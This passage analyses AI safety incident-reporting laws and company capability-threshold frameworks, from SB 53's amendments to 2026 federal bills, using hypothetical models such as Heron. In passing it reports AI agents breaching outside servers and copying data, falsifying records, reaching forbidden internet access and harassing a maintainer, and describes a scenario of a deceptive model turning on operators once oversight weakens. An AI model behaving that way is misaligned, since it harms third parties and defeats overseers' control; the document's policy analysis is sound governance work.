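Amendments had already tied the bill's penalties more closely to harm before it reached the governor. In August 2024, Wiener removed a perjury penalty and changed the legal standard for the safety of developers' models, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. According to ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle*, another amendment stopped the attorney general from seeking civil penalties unless harm had occurred or there was an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped its tests but caused no harm or imminent threat would probably have paid nothing.

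Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he criticized it for covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialized ones could be just as dangerous. Shrike, the invented virus-design model, is an example of such a model. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. But he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He therefore objected to using size and cost as a proxy for danger, and in those passages he did not favor reports after harm over reports before it.

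Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* gives a less flattering explanation, that Newsom "buckled under industry pressure". This is a commentator's judgment about his motives, but it is consistent with his later signing of SB 53, which kept the same computation threshold he had criticized and added a revenue test that excluded small developers even more clearly.

### What the state's experts recommended

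After the veto, Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders to oversee a report on how to govern frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was published on June 17 and did not endorse any bill. One of its eight principles was that governments should collect reports of adverse events, meaning harms and malfunctions that appear once people are using a system. According to the report, even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm.

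The idea of incident reporting came from other fields. In a passage that the Assembly committee quoted, the experts pointed to government systems that gather reports of medical complications, equipment malfunctions and near misses. They called such a system a first step toward measuring the costs and benefits of regulation. A state could use incident reports to learn which AI rules it needed.

The experts did not recommend waiting for harm, however. Their principles count predictions, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harms. They also drew attention to warnings that officials could read only because companies had chosen to publish them. Google had announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning alert threshold" and that a revised version might, within months, give significant help with major cyberattacks. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models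 were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

### The notice that California dropped

The version of SB 53 that reached the committee in July 2025 listed four reportable events. The committee proposed a fifth, and Wiener agreed to it. A developer would have had 15 days to notify the attorney general after a model first reached a "dangerous capability or catastrophic risk threshold" defined in the developer's own safety protocol. The bill called this a critical safety incident, although the developer would have been reporting a capability.

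One of the committee's arguments for thresholds was that outside experts could test a model against the same thresholds and so check whether the developer's reports were accurate.

For Heron, the May 4 test would have triggered a report due by May 19, 113 days before the hospitals lost their records. Under SB 53 as enacted, the first incident report would be due on October 15, if the attack counted as a reportable incident.

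The clause had weaknesses that would have mattered in 2026:

- It covered thresholds a model had attained, not those a developer could not rule out. OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that Astra met its Critical threshold for hacking, so the report would have been due by September 16, almost two weeks after the company began releasing the model.
- "For the first time" could mean the first time for each model or the first time for any of the developer's models. On the second reading, Heron's successor could have the same ability without anyone telling the state.
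- Each developer wrote its own thresholds. A company with no threshold for hacking, as at Anthropic, would have owed no notice about Heron.

The committee approved the bill with its amendments on July 16, and the Assembly amended the text the next day, according to FastDemocracy. More amendments followed on September 2 and September 5. The table compares the text Wiener accepted in July with the September 5 version, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed for a second hearing.

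| Provision | Text agreed in July 2025 | Text of September 5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Reportable without any harm | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury, or damage to or loss of property | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside tests designed to elicit it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
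| First reaching a capability threshold | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published on the developer's website | Summarized confidentially for the state |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, for repeated knowing violations that create serious danger | $1 million |

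The July wording might well have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. It defined property as "tangible or intangible", so the state could have argued that agents that ran code on another company's servers and copied its private data had caused a loss of property, even though nobody was hurt. The falsified records that METR found would also have been easier to fit under the deception item, because the state would not have had to show a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have contested both points, but its case would have been harder than under the enacted law.

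San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* quotes Wiener's communications director as saying that the cuts came out of discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. In an interview on September 17, Wiener said he could not recall many of the details.

Six days earlier, he had described the main amendments to the committee, including the new revenue threshold, the $1 million penalty, the attorney general's loss of rulemaking power and the confidential reports on internal use. The hearing is transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). He did not mention the narrower list of incidents or the missing threshold item, and no member asked about either. The committee passed the bill 12 to 1. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, the Assembly then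 approved it 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, and it became law on September 29.

### New York follows California

New York's RAISE Act changed in the same direction. The act, which both houses of the legislature had passed by July 2025, set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It covered events that provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* described New York's plan that autumn as requiring reports of potential serious harm "even before an incident happens".

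This is a little too generous, since the act still required an event as evidence, though a near miss could have been enough. After a firewall blocked Heron's attempt to reach the open internet on May 18, New York might have received a report within days.

The amended act of March 2026 copied California's four events instead, though New York kept its shorter deadline. The most likely explanation, inferred from the text, is that New York wanted its law to match one that large developers already had to obey. If so, the cuts made in Sacramento in the summer of 2025 also determined what New York and later Illinois would learn about dangerous models.

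### Testing the explanations

Industry opposition is the explanation with the best evidence. The September analysis states that the legislature narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns," and the changes it lists include limiting some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. This directly explains the injury conditions.

It explains the loss of the capability notice less directly, because the analysis does not list that change. One change it does list may cover the loss: the legislature merged the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, and the item on capability thresholds had relied on the older term. The merger could have led the drafters to drop the item, though they could easily have reworded it to keep it.

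The industry letters that the committee reproduced don't settle the matter, because they address versions of the bill without the threshold item. Those in the July analysis were about the bill before the committee added the item, and the one in the September analysis was about the bill after the item was removed. When the California Chamber of Commerce asked lawmakers in July to "eliminate vague triggers", it must have meant the four original events. Companies also objected to incident reports. The Chamber called the whole approach to incidents unworkable, because a developer might have to report on a model that somebody else had modified and was running.

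The Chamber of Progress, a tech industry association, warned in a letter that companies could face liability or investigation over what a model "might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". This objection applies more strongly to capability notices, since a notice about Heron's May test would describe what the model might enable. The letter also recommended using capabilities, instead of the cost of computing power, to decide which models the law covers. The two positions are compatible because a capability test for coverage could exempt a company's harmless large models, such as Dodo, whereas a capability trigger for reports would add to what the company has to tell the state.

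Anthropic supported the final bill, while CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists OpenAI among the opponents, who wanted a national policy instead. Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments. Newsom had vetoed Encode's previous bill, so the group had good reason to accept what his staff asked for. It is unknown whether his staff asked for this cut.

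Laws may have chosen incidents because an event is easier to define than an ability, but this explanation is mostly inference, and the July draft is evidence against it. The drafters did not have to define an ability such as "can break into a well-defended network", because they used whatever thresholds the company had already published. They had more trouble with events. The final law left "loss of control" undefined, and the Chamber of Commerce complained that the terms for incidents were vague and contradictory.

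The explanation works better for enforcement. A prosecutor can prove that hospital records were locked, but to prove that a company should have concluded in May that its model had reached a threshold, the prosecutor would have to argue about test methods with the people who designed the tests.

**Incident reporting creates work for companies only when an incident happens.** A legislature can require it knowing that most developers will have almost nothing to do in most years. Wiener called SB 53 "light touch", and lobbyists had complained about the burden of paperwork, so such a requirement fits the mood of the negotiations.

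The paperwork burden doesn't explain the final text very well, because large developers must produce frameworks, release reports and, by default, quarterly summaries whether or not anything goes wrong. The Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups called the quarterly summaries unnecessary, but the legislature kept them. Notifying officials when a model first reached a threshold would have taken much less work, because the developer would already have run the test and the form asked only for a date, the reasons and a short description. Companies may have worried more about how officials would respond to the notice than about writing it. This is a guess, but the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows that the worry would have been reasonable.

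**Breach-reporting laws offered a pattern.** The expert report is direct evidence that California borrowed from reporting systems elsewhere, but the examples the committee quoted concern medicine and equipment, not stolen data. The link to cybersecurity is clearer in New York and Illinois. Both use a 72-hour deadline that starts when there is a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, much like the federal cybersecurity rule CISA has drafted. The similar wording suggests copying but does not prove it.

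The pattern set by other industries also doesn't explain why lawmakers copied only part of it. Drug companies have to report side effects, but they must also show regulators that a drug is safe and effective before they sell it. California adopted something like the reporting duty but, after the veto of SB 1047, gave up on anything like the duty to show safety before sale.

The 2023 federal reporting duty rested on an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation explains why no federal agency was collecting developers' test results by the time SB 53 passed, but not why states chose incident reporting. The federal duty was still in force when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and his message cited the national security guidance that a federal institute was preparing. By July 2025 the duty had ended, which gave California more reason to require capability notices of its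 own.

The simplest explanation is bargaining. Lawmakers wanted both kinds of report, industry and the governor's office wanted a narrower bill, and the sponsors gave way on the duties that applied before anyone was hurt. The sources support this account, except that for the threshold item only the timing is known, not whether the sponsors gave it up in bargaining.

### How companies came to use thresholds

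Companies had a different problem, which was deciding when to apply their strictest safeguards. Safeguards cost money and make products less useful, so a developer does not want to apply the strictest ones to a model that is too weak to be dangerous. It also can't wait for a disaster to learn that they were needed. With a capability threshold, the company names a dangerous ability in advance, tests for it as models improve, and promises stronger protection once a model has it.

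Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Its safety levels were loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories, which require stricter containment for deadlier germs. OpenAI followed with the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including the large American developers and the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company could reduce them, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies also agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

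The Seoul text mentions governments only briefly. Companies should share details that are too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". The text sets no deadline and does not list reaching a threshold as a reason to contact anyone. Heron's developer could have signed it, found the dangerous ability on May 4, strengthened its safeguards and told no official without breaking its commitments.

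Thresholds also suited the companies because developers can see a model's abilities grow in their own tests, months before any customer can misuse them. Legislatures see little until a company publishes something or somebody gets hurt. Each side based its rules on the information it already had, which may explain the split as well as any theory of regulation does. A law could have closed this information gap by requiring companies to report what they saw, as the July draft of SB 53 tried to do.

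### Revising a promise

A company can also change its own policy far more easily than a legislature can change a statute. For example, when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped its promises to notify the US government and to pause. It also reworded its threshold for automated AI research, which it reworded twice more that year.

In a September 2025 letter supporting SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, Anthropic warned that without the law, competition might push developers to cut back on safety work and disclose less. Five months later, the law was in force, but Anthropic still dropped its promise to pause and gave competition as the reason. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the new policy also committed the company to regular public Risk Reports, which disclose more than many competitors do.

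SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, but allows it to make a material change if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model whose safeguards fail a certain test, and the safeguards on its model Heron fail on June 20. If the company releases Heron on July 1 anyway, it has broken its framework and could owe up to $1 million. If it deletes the promise on June 25, releases Heron on July 1 and publishes the new framework with its reasons by July 25, it has probably complied with this part of the law.

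The law does make such a change visible, and a developer might find the justification embarrassing to write. But the law may also cover fewer promises than expected. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for California, so a commitment that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy might not be enforceable under SB 53.

Under the notice requirement that California dropped, developers would have told the state when a model reached a threshold "as defined in" their own protocols, so each of Anthropic's three rewordings in 2026 could have changed what the company had to report. A company could have reported less by raising its thresholds or deleting one. A legislature could reduce this risk by naming a few abilities in the statute as a minimum, as H.R. 9477 does, and letting companies add their own.

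### Thresholds inside, incidents outside

Laws and company frameworks each include some of the other's approach. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess capability thresholds, and how they apply safeguards when an assessment shows they are needed. OpenAI's May 2026 framework includes a procedure for reporting incidents to the authorities.

However, both require the company to take internal action, such as adding safeguards, when a model reaches a threshold, and to tell someone outside the company when an incident happens.

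California's legislature accepted capability thresholds as a tool for managing risk and wrote them into law on those terms. Companies had not chosen thresholds as a way of warning governments. Neither the laws nor the company frameworks require developers to tell officials when a threshold is reached, a duty that would link the two systems.

Industry opinion has since shifted somewhat. OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law by adding a duty to monitor models. It did not ask for a duty to send capability notices. Newsom, whose office helped negotiate the cuts, leaves office in January 2027, so any new version would go to a different governor.

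### The bills in Congress after the November elections

The federal proposals of 2026 mix the two triggers much more freely than the states do. H.R. 9477, which lists dangerous abilities and incidents together, dates from June 25, three weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on its servers. The bill's call for the government to hear about both was therefore not a response to that breach.

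| Proposal | What the government would receive | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Reports of incidents, some near misses and dangerous abilities, within seven days | In a House committee since June |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Incident reports within 72 hours, large developers' reports of catastrophic risks, and referrals from outside evaluators | Under revision in the House |
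| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Reports within 15 days of incidents, most of which need not have caused harm | In a House committee |
| American AI Security Act | The model itself, for review before release | Introduced in the House on November 10 |
| AEGIS Act | Developers' incident reports, and evaluators' reports of imminent risks | A draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress |

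Only H.R. 9477 contains a straightforward requirement to give notice of a capability. The FRONTIER Act comes close with its reports of catastrophic risks. The American AI Security Act would reduce the need for such notice for models headed for release, because officials would test them. The Kill Switch Act would require a report when a model hides an ability from its monitors, but not when it merely has the ability.

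The November 3 elections did not change the text or status of any of these bills. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed will lapse when the new one convenes on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and start over in committee. To become law before then, a House bill would need to pass both chambers in identical form and get the president's signature within about five weeks. That looks very unlikely for the FRONTIER Act, whose text was still changing in late November.

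The next Congress could take up the same ideas. Until it acts, the list of reportable events that California adopted in September 2025 will keep spreading. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on January 1, two days before the federal bills expire, and three states will then require reports of the same four events.

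## Matching the trigger to the danger

Three of the four events on the states' shared list count only after somebody has been hurt or, in one case, property has been destroyed. Waiting for harm is a sensible way to learn about a danger if the first harmful event comes early, does little damage and gets noticed. Only some of the dangers that developers test for are likely to give this kind of warning.

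| Danger | What a capability notice would tell a government | What a near-miss report would tell it | What an incident report would tell it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | A model may help people make one, so slow defenses should start now | A model gave somebody real help, or police stopped a plot | How the attackers made the weapon; too late for the first attack |
| Cyberattacks | Which systems to repair before attackers have the ability | Which method almost worked | Which method is in use; too late for the first victims, but not for others |
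| Loss of control | A model could get past its controls, though not that it would | A model tried, and what stopped it | Which controls failed; too late if nobody can regain control |
| Automated AI research | How far AI is speeding up its own development | Probably nothing | What a later, more capable model did; too late |

### Biological weapons

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet facility and killed 68 people within six weeks. Ortega compares this with an estimate that a pandemic pathogen escaping from a laboratory could kill tens of millions. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so outbreaks stay fairly small. If a group designed a virus to spread, officials might never see a small first outbreak, and the group's failed attempts would happen in private.

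When police stop a plot before anyone is hurt, the near miss is easy to misread. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran ten cases through a series of questions meant to identify AI incidents that need an international response. One case was an alleged plot in India involving the poison ricin. They discarded it at the first question, whether AI was a cause, because nobody had confirmed that it was and the accused already knew some toxicology. That is reasonable for one plot, but a government that relied on near misses for warning might see only one and discard it.

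A developer can see that its model explained how to make a poison but not what the user did next, and the police can find the poison without knowing about the conversation. Gomez and colleagues therefore want some events, including a model's help with a chemical or biological weapon, to be reportable before anyone confirms harm. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. The equivalent for AI would be a duty to report any conversation in which a model gave real help with a listed agent.

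A capability notice would come earlier still, which matters because the defenses are slow to build. Companies that make DNA to order need better ways to spot dangerous sequences, and vaccines take time to develop. But the capability is hard to measure. Even a randomized trial with 153 novices was inconclusive about whether mid-2025 models helped them, so it makes sense to require notice whenever a developer can't rule the capability out. Many of those notices would concern harmless models, but little would be wasted if officials responded by improving DNA screening, which protects against every model. False alarms would do far more harm if officials used them to delay releases.

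An incident report could still help doctors after an attack. If the developer kept the conversations, scientists could learn from them how the attackers had altered the virus. Even late information can save lives. In 2003 Singapore began quarantining people within a month of its first SARS case and contained the outbreak within 11 weeks.

### Cyberattacks

Attackers often use AI, and many of their attacks are small enough to learn from. Gomez and colleagues include a case in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's coding agent to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries, until Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. Under the researchers' questions, this case went straight to the highest level of response. Under California's list, espionage that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage would normally not be reportable.

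The harm threshold also misses campaigns of minor attacks. Suppose a gang uses Heron to shut down the records of 30 clinics for a day each. No single shutdown is a catastrophe, but together they show that somebody has a method that works on clinics. California's law applies its threshold to the harm from "a single incident". The European Union's rules for banks and other financial firms require a firm to combine related computer incidents that share a root cause. Their thresholds are also much lower, such as 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours or a cost above €100,000. A similar rule for AI would catch the attacks on the 30 clinics if one office could see the reports together.

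Near misses in this field can reveal mistakes before they do much harm. Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens, which software uses in place of a password. Little harm followed, and operators of similar platforms could check for the same mistake.

A capability notice is useful for a shorter time than an incident report. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a hypothetical case in which a developer finds partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure, and tells the government. Officials confirm the result and work with the company to find and repair flaws. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little.

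The scenario shows why advance notice is worth having, but it gives defenders a year. By recent estimates, open models trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months, so defenders might have only that long to make repairs. After that, they would have to protect whatever they had not repaired by learning quickly from attacks, which requires incident reports with a low harm threshold and a short deadline.

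### Loss of control

The breaches that companies disclosed in 2026 mostly began in tests, training runs or internal work, where the developer is usually the first who could notice them. Outsiders see some odd behavior too. In another case that Gomez and colleagues examined, an AI coding agent researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its proposed change. Nobody identified the operator or the underlying model, so nobody could have asked the developer for a report.

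Near-miss reports are probably the most valuable kind here. When a firewall stops an agent from reaching the internet, officials can learn what the agent was trying to do and how many barriers were left. They learn less from a capability notice, because a model that could disable its monitoring might never try. Outsiders can also do little in response to one. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* adds a condition for this danger alone, that the developer must have enough security to keep hold of the model while others prepare.

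Relying on near misses assumes that a model that will one day cause serious trouble will cause minor trouble first. That may be false for a capable model that deceives its developer. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) describes a scenario, taken from earlier work on AI risk, in which a model quietly gains influence and turns on its operators only when oversight weakens. Until then, its record would contain no near misses, which would reassure officials. The main source of warning would then be tests of whether a model can deceive its monitors. An incident report might come too late to matter, since governments have no equivalent for AI of the central bank that rescues a failing financial system.

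### Automated AI research

Suppose Heron's developer lets the model run most of the company's research, and the next version takes three months to build instead of a year. There has been no break-in or control failure, and customers are pleased, so the company has no incident or near miss to report.

Barnett argues that governments should be able to restrain weaker systems that can speed up AI development, because such systems may lead to catastrophically dangerous successors. He adds that the weaker systems may be less obviously dangerous than a model that can do harm directly. Faster development also leaves less time to act on every other warning. If the pace of progress doubles, a government that takes six months to respond to a notice will face a year's worth of progress at the old pace by the time it acts.

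A notice would therefore have to rest on measurements, and companies published several in 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human review of the code Claude writes had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company compared this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts hold it back.

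The law also shows how little the 80 percent figure settles. If writing code takes up a share *p* of research work, and AI does a share *s* of the coding instantly, research speeds up by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − *ps*).

With *s* at 80 percent and *p* at one half, the factor is 1.67. Coding would have to take up at least five-eighths of the work for this alone to double the pace, which is roughly the speed set by Anthropic's current threshold. The formula ignores experiments that nobody would have tried if the code had taken longer to write, so it could understate the effect. An official who received only the 80 percent figure could not tell whether research had sped up slightly or a great deal.

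On September 6, OpenAI announced that, according to its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern", which it defines by the tasks the system can do. The system must be able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A chart reproduced in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* shows every category of research activity rising since the start of the year, but more activity need not mean faster progress. Similarly, eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* says the company's figure of 3.1 workdays measures how much work it hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

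OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions don't match. One threshold in an earlier Anthropic policy was a model that could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company. OpenAI's intern would probably fall short of that, since people still direct it. Anthropic's next higher threshold was a dramatic acceleration in the growth of AI capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the company had defined this quite precisely in numbers but hadn't indicated how it would measure it.

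Outside tests can't fill the gap. On CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce published research from its code and data, AI systems scored about 20 percent in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring that requires direct evidence from inside the companies.

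A useful notice could give officials:

- the share of research tasks that agents finish without help, sorted by how long each would take a person
- the amount of computing power that the company gives to those agents
- how much of the agents' work staff still review
- the pace of progress compared with the years before agents did the work

These numbers move gradually, so a quarterly report with fixed definitions would suit them better than a single alarm. The company could also be required to give immediate notice if a number jumped or if the company changed a definition. H.R. 9477 would miss most of this because it covers only "unprompted" research.

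OpenAI has made part of the case for such reports. It argued in its September post that transparency about incidents, risks and safeguards is "necessary, but not sufficient", because the public also needs to understand how AI drives research inside the companies. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Companies have a reason to announce that AI speeds up their research, since it impresses investors. They would have less reason if doing so could lead officials to restrict that research.

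### Four proposals that combine the triggers

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) puts harms, near misses and dangerous capabilities into one reporting scheme. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Ortega and Mehta have each designed systems that would also collect more than one kind of report.

| Proposal | Who reports | What they report | Who receives it | When |
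|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Developers | Training runs, test results, harms, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Government; other developers and outside experts get the parts on risks and safeguards | Left open |
| *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* | Anyone who finds a dangerous ability, including outside researchers | Evidence of the ability | A government coordinator, which alerts the agencies and companies able to respond | On discovery, ideally before release |
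| Ortega | Developers of released frontier systems | Any event that weakens the company's written case that its system is safe | A government agency | Within 24 hours of discovery |
| Mehta | Company staff, contracted testers, independent researchers and government evaluators | Dangerous abilities, signs of lost control, security breaches and alignment failures in internal models | A government clearinghouse, which alerts expert groups | On discovery |

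*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes a process well suited to the threat of biological weapons. In its example, academics test a biological design tool before release and find that, with extra software and training, it can design dangerous viruses. Models of AI progress suggest that many others could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months. The academics tell the developer, which must tell the coordinator. If it doesn't, the academics can do so themselves. A defense laboratory checks the finding by experiment, and agencies work with DNA suppliers on screening that doesn't rely on similarity to known germs.

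This would catch Shrike, the invented virus-design model that is too small to fall under today's training-size rules, as long as somebody tested it. But the reporting duty in the scenario rested on President Biden's executive order or on a law that Congress has not passed. Researchers could also break the law if confirming a result meant making something illegal. Early notice helps only while attackers don't know about the ability or can't get a model that has it, and each additional tester might reveal it.

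Ortega's plan would produce an earlier report of the hospital cyberattack than most of the bills would. If Heron's developer spotted the gang on August 13, its report would be due on August 14, 26 days before the gang locked the records. The developer already knew that Heron could break into networks, so its written case for safety would have to rest on its safeguards, which the gang had got past. But a hobbyist who got past them for fun would also have weakened that case. Ortega doesn't say how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim, so officials might receive a handful of reports or thousands.

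Ortega also concedes that companies would have reason to make as few claims as possible. He suggests that an agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nuclear regulation offers some support for reporting weakened defenses. One American plant had to notify regulators in 2024 because a backup containment facility had been out of service for eight hours, though no meltdown was expected. Ortega does not settle how the plan would apply to open models. This is a serious omission because the ability spreads to them within months.

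Mehta's system is meant for internal models, so loss of control is the fairest test of it. A group of experts independent of OpenAI would have received reports of the message boards and forbidden internet access that the company's staff saw in late May. The clearinghouse could also have compared reports from several developers, more than one of which had agents enter outside systems in 2026.

The second layer of the system sets safeguards according to scores, an approach adapted from rules that require banks to hold more capital against riskier loans. One score multiplies a model's effective training computation by two ratings between 0 and 1, one for how independently it acts and one for how many outside systems and users it can affect. Suppose a model's effective training computation is 10^26 operations and its independence is rated 0.8. Its developer believes it is isolated and rates its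 reach 0.01, so the score is 8 × 10^23. If its agents have found a way onto the internet and the true reach is 0.3, the score should be 30 times as high.

Mehta anticipates part of this problem by setting a minimum reach for very capable models and recalculating whenever reach changes. But someone has to notice the change, and at OpenAI the people who handled the July security incident didn't know what another team had seen in May. A failed danger test would tighten controls immediately, even if the scores had not yet been updated. The system would start as a voluntary pilot, because no US agency has the power to require these reports. Mehta also warns that a government could misuse the clearinghouse to spy on or coerce AI companies.

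Automated AI research fits badly into the scheme that Kolt and colleagues propose. Their open-ended list of dangerous capabilities includes long-term planning and power-seeking, but not the ability to do AI research. They would share evidence of dangerous capabilities with every developer that contributes its own. Evidence that a model could help someone make a virus might help rivals strengthen their safeguards. But a detailed account of how a company's agents sped up its research would teach competitors to do the same. Such a report should go only to the government, where their scheme already sends commercially sensitive details of training. They also ask whether reports should be due on a set date or when a threshold is crossed. A set date is better for automated research, because there may be no agreed threshold.

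### How each kind of report could correct the other

A threshold is a guess about which abilities lead to harm, and incidents can prove it wrong. Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that can break into a defended network unaided, then learns that petty criminals have broken into one using a model it rated well below that threshold. Either its tests missed something, or the threshold is too high because a weaker model can break in with modest human help. Kolt and colleagues expect developers to update their safety levels as reports come in. Ortega would let the government order changes at every relevant company.

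A lack of incidents proves much less than an incident does, especially for rare disasters. Suppose officials want to know whether the yearly chance of an AI-assisted biological attack is 1 percent or 10 percent. Five years without an attack would occur 95 percent of the time if the chance is 1 percent and 59 percent of the time if it is 10 percent, so such a period would barely help them tell which is right. Cyberattacks are frequent enough for incident counts to be more informative. Two attacks a week would produce about 16 incidents in two months, and four a week would produce about 32. A company could therefore reasonably raise a hacking threshold that had caused many pointless alarms, but it shouldn't raise a biological threshold just because no attack had happened yet.

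Investigators can in turn use thresholds to decide where to look. Take the developer whose staff must read about 1,000 flagged conversations, out of a million, to find 9 of 10 real cases of misuse. If a test has shown that the model is dangerously good at breaking into networks, they could start with the 50,000 conversations on that subject. If 9 of the 10 cases are there, the filter would flag about 8 of them, along with about 50 harmless conversations. The narrower search would miss one more case, but staff would read only about a seventeenth as many conversations.

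No search of company logs would reveal some patterns. Gomez and colleagues cite a Russian influence campaign that intelligence agencies, journalists and outside auditors uncovered, and conclude that even perfect information-sharing between developers would not have found it.

Both kinds of correction need many reports of minor incidents, and few rules produce them. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rule, as of April 2026, that required near misses to be reported. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which assesses official safety arrangements, tests whether they cover near misses separately from whether they impose a duty to report. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 19 of 27 rules on reporting serious incidents state no penalty for failing to report. The survey also describes two ways to get more reports. South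 Korea's guidance for financial firms requires a report when there is merely a concern that an incident may occur, and India's national database of AI incidents does not punish those who report.

Researchers have argued for combining the triggers, but nobody has shown that it works. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* drew on interviews with 66 experts, Kolt and colleagues and Ortega reason largely from other industries, and Mehta reports no experiments. The closest thing to a trial is the work of Gomez and colleagues, who examined ten cases using questions that combine confirmed harm, near misses and a short list of events that count even without harm. They classed five cases as needing an international response and two as needing an alert, and discarded three. But they designed the questions and chose the cases themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have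 judged some differently.

Mehta proposes exercises that would come closer to an experiment. Teams would play out events such as an insider helping a model escape, then compare responses under the new system and under current practice. They would measure how quickly officials sorted the reports and how many recommended fixes companies adopted. The exercises could show whether warnings reach the right people sooner, but not whether the thresholds are in the right place, because the organizers would have decided beforehand which models were dangerous.
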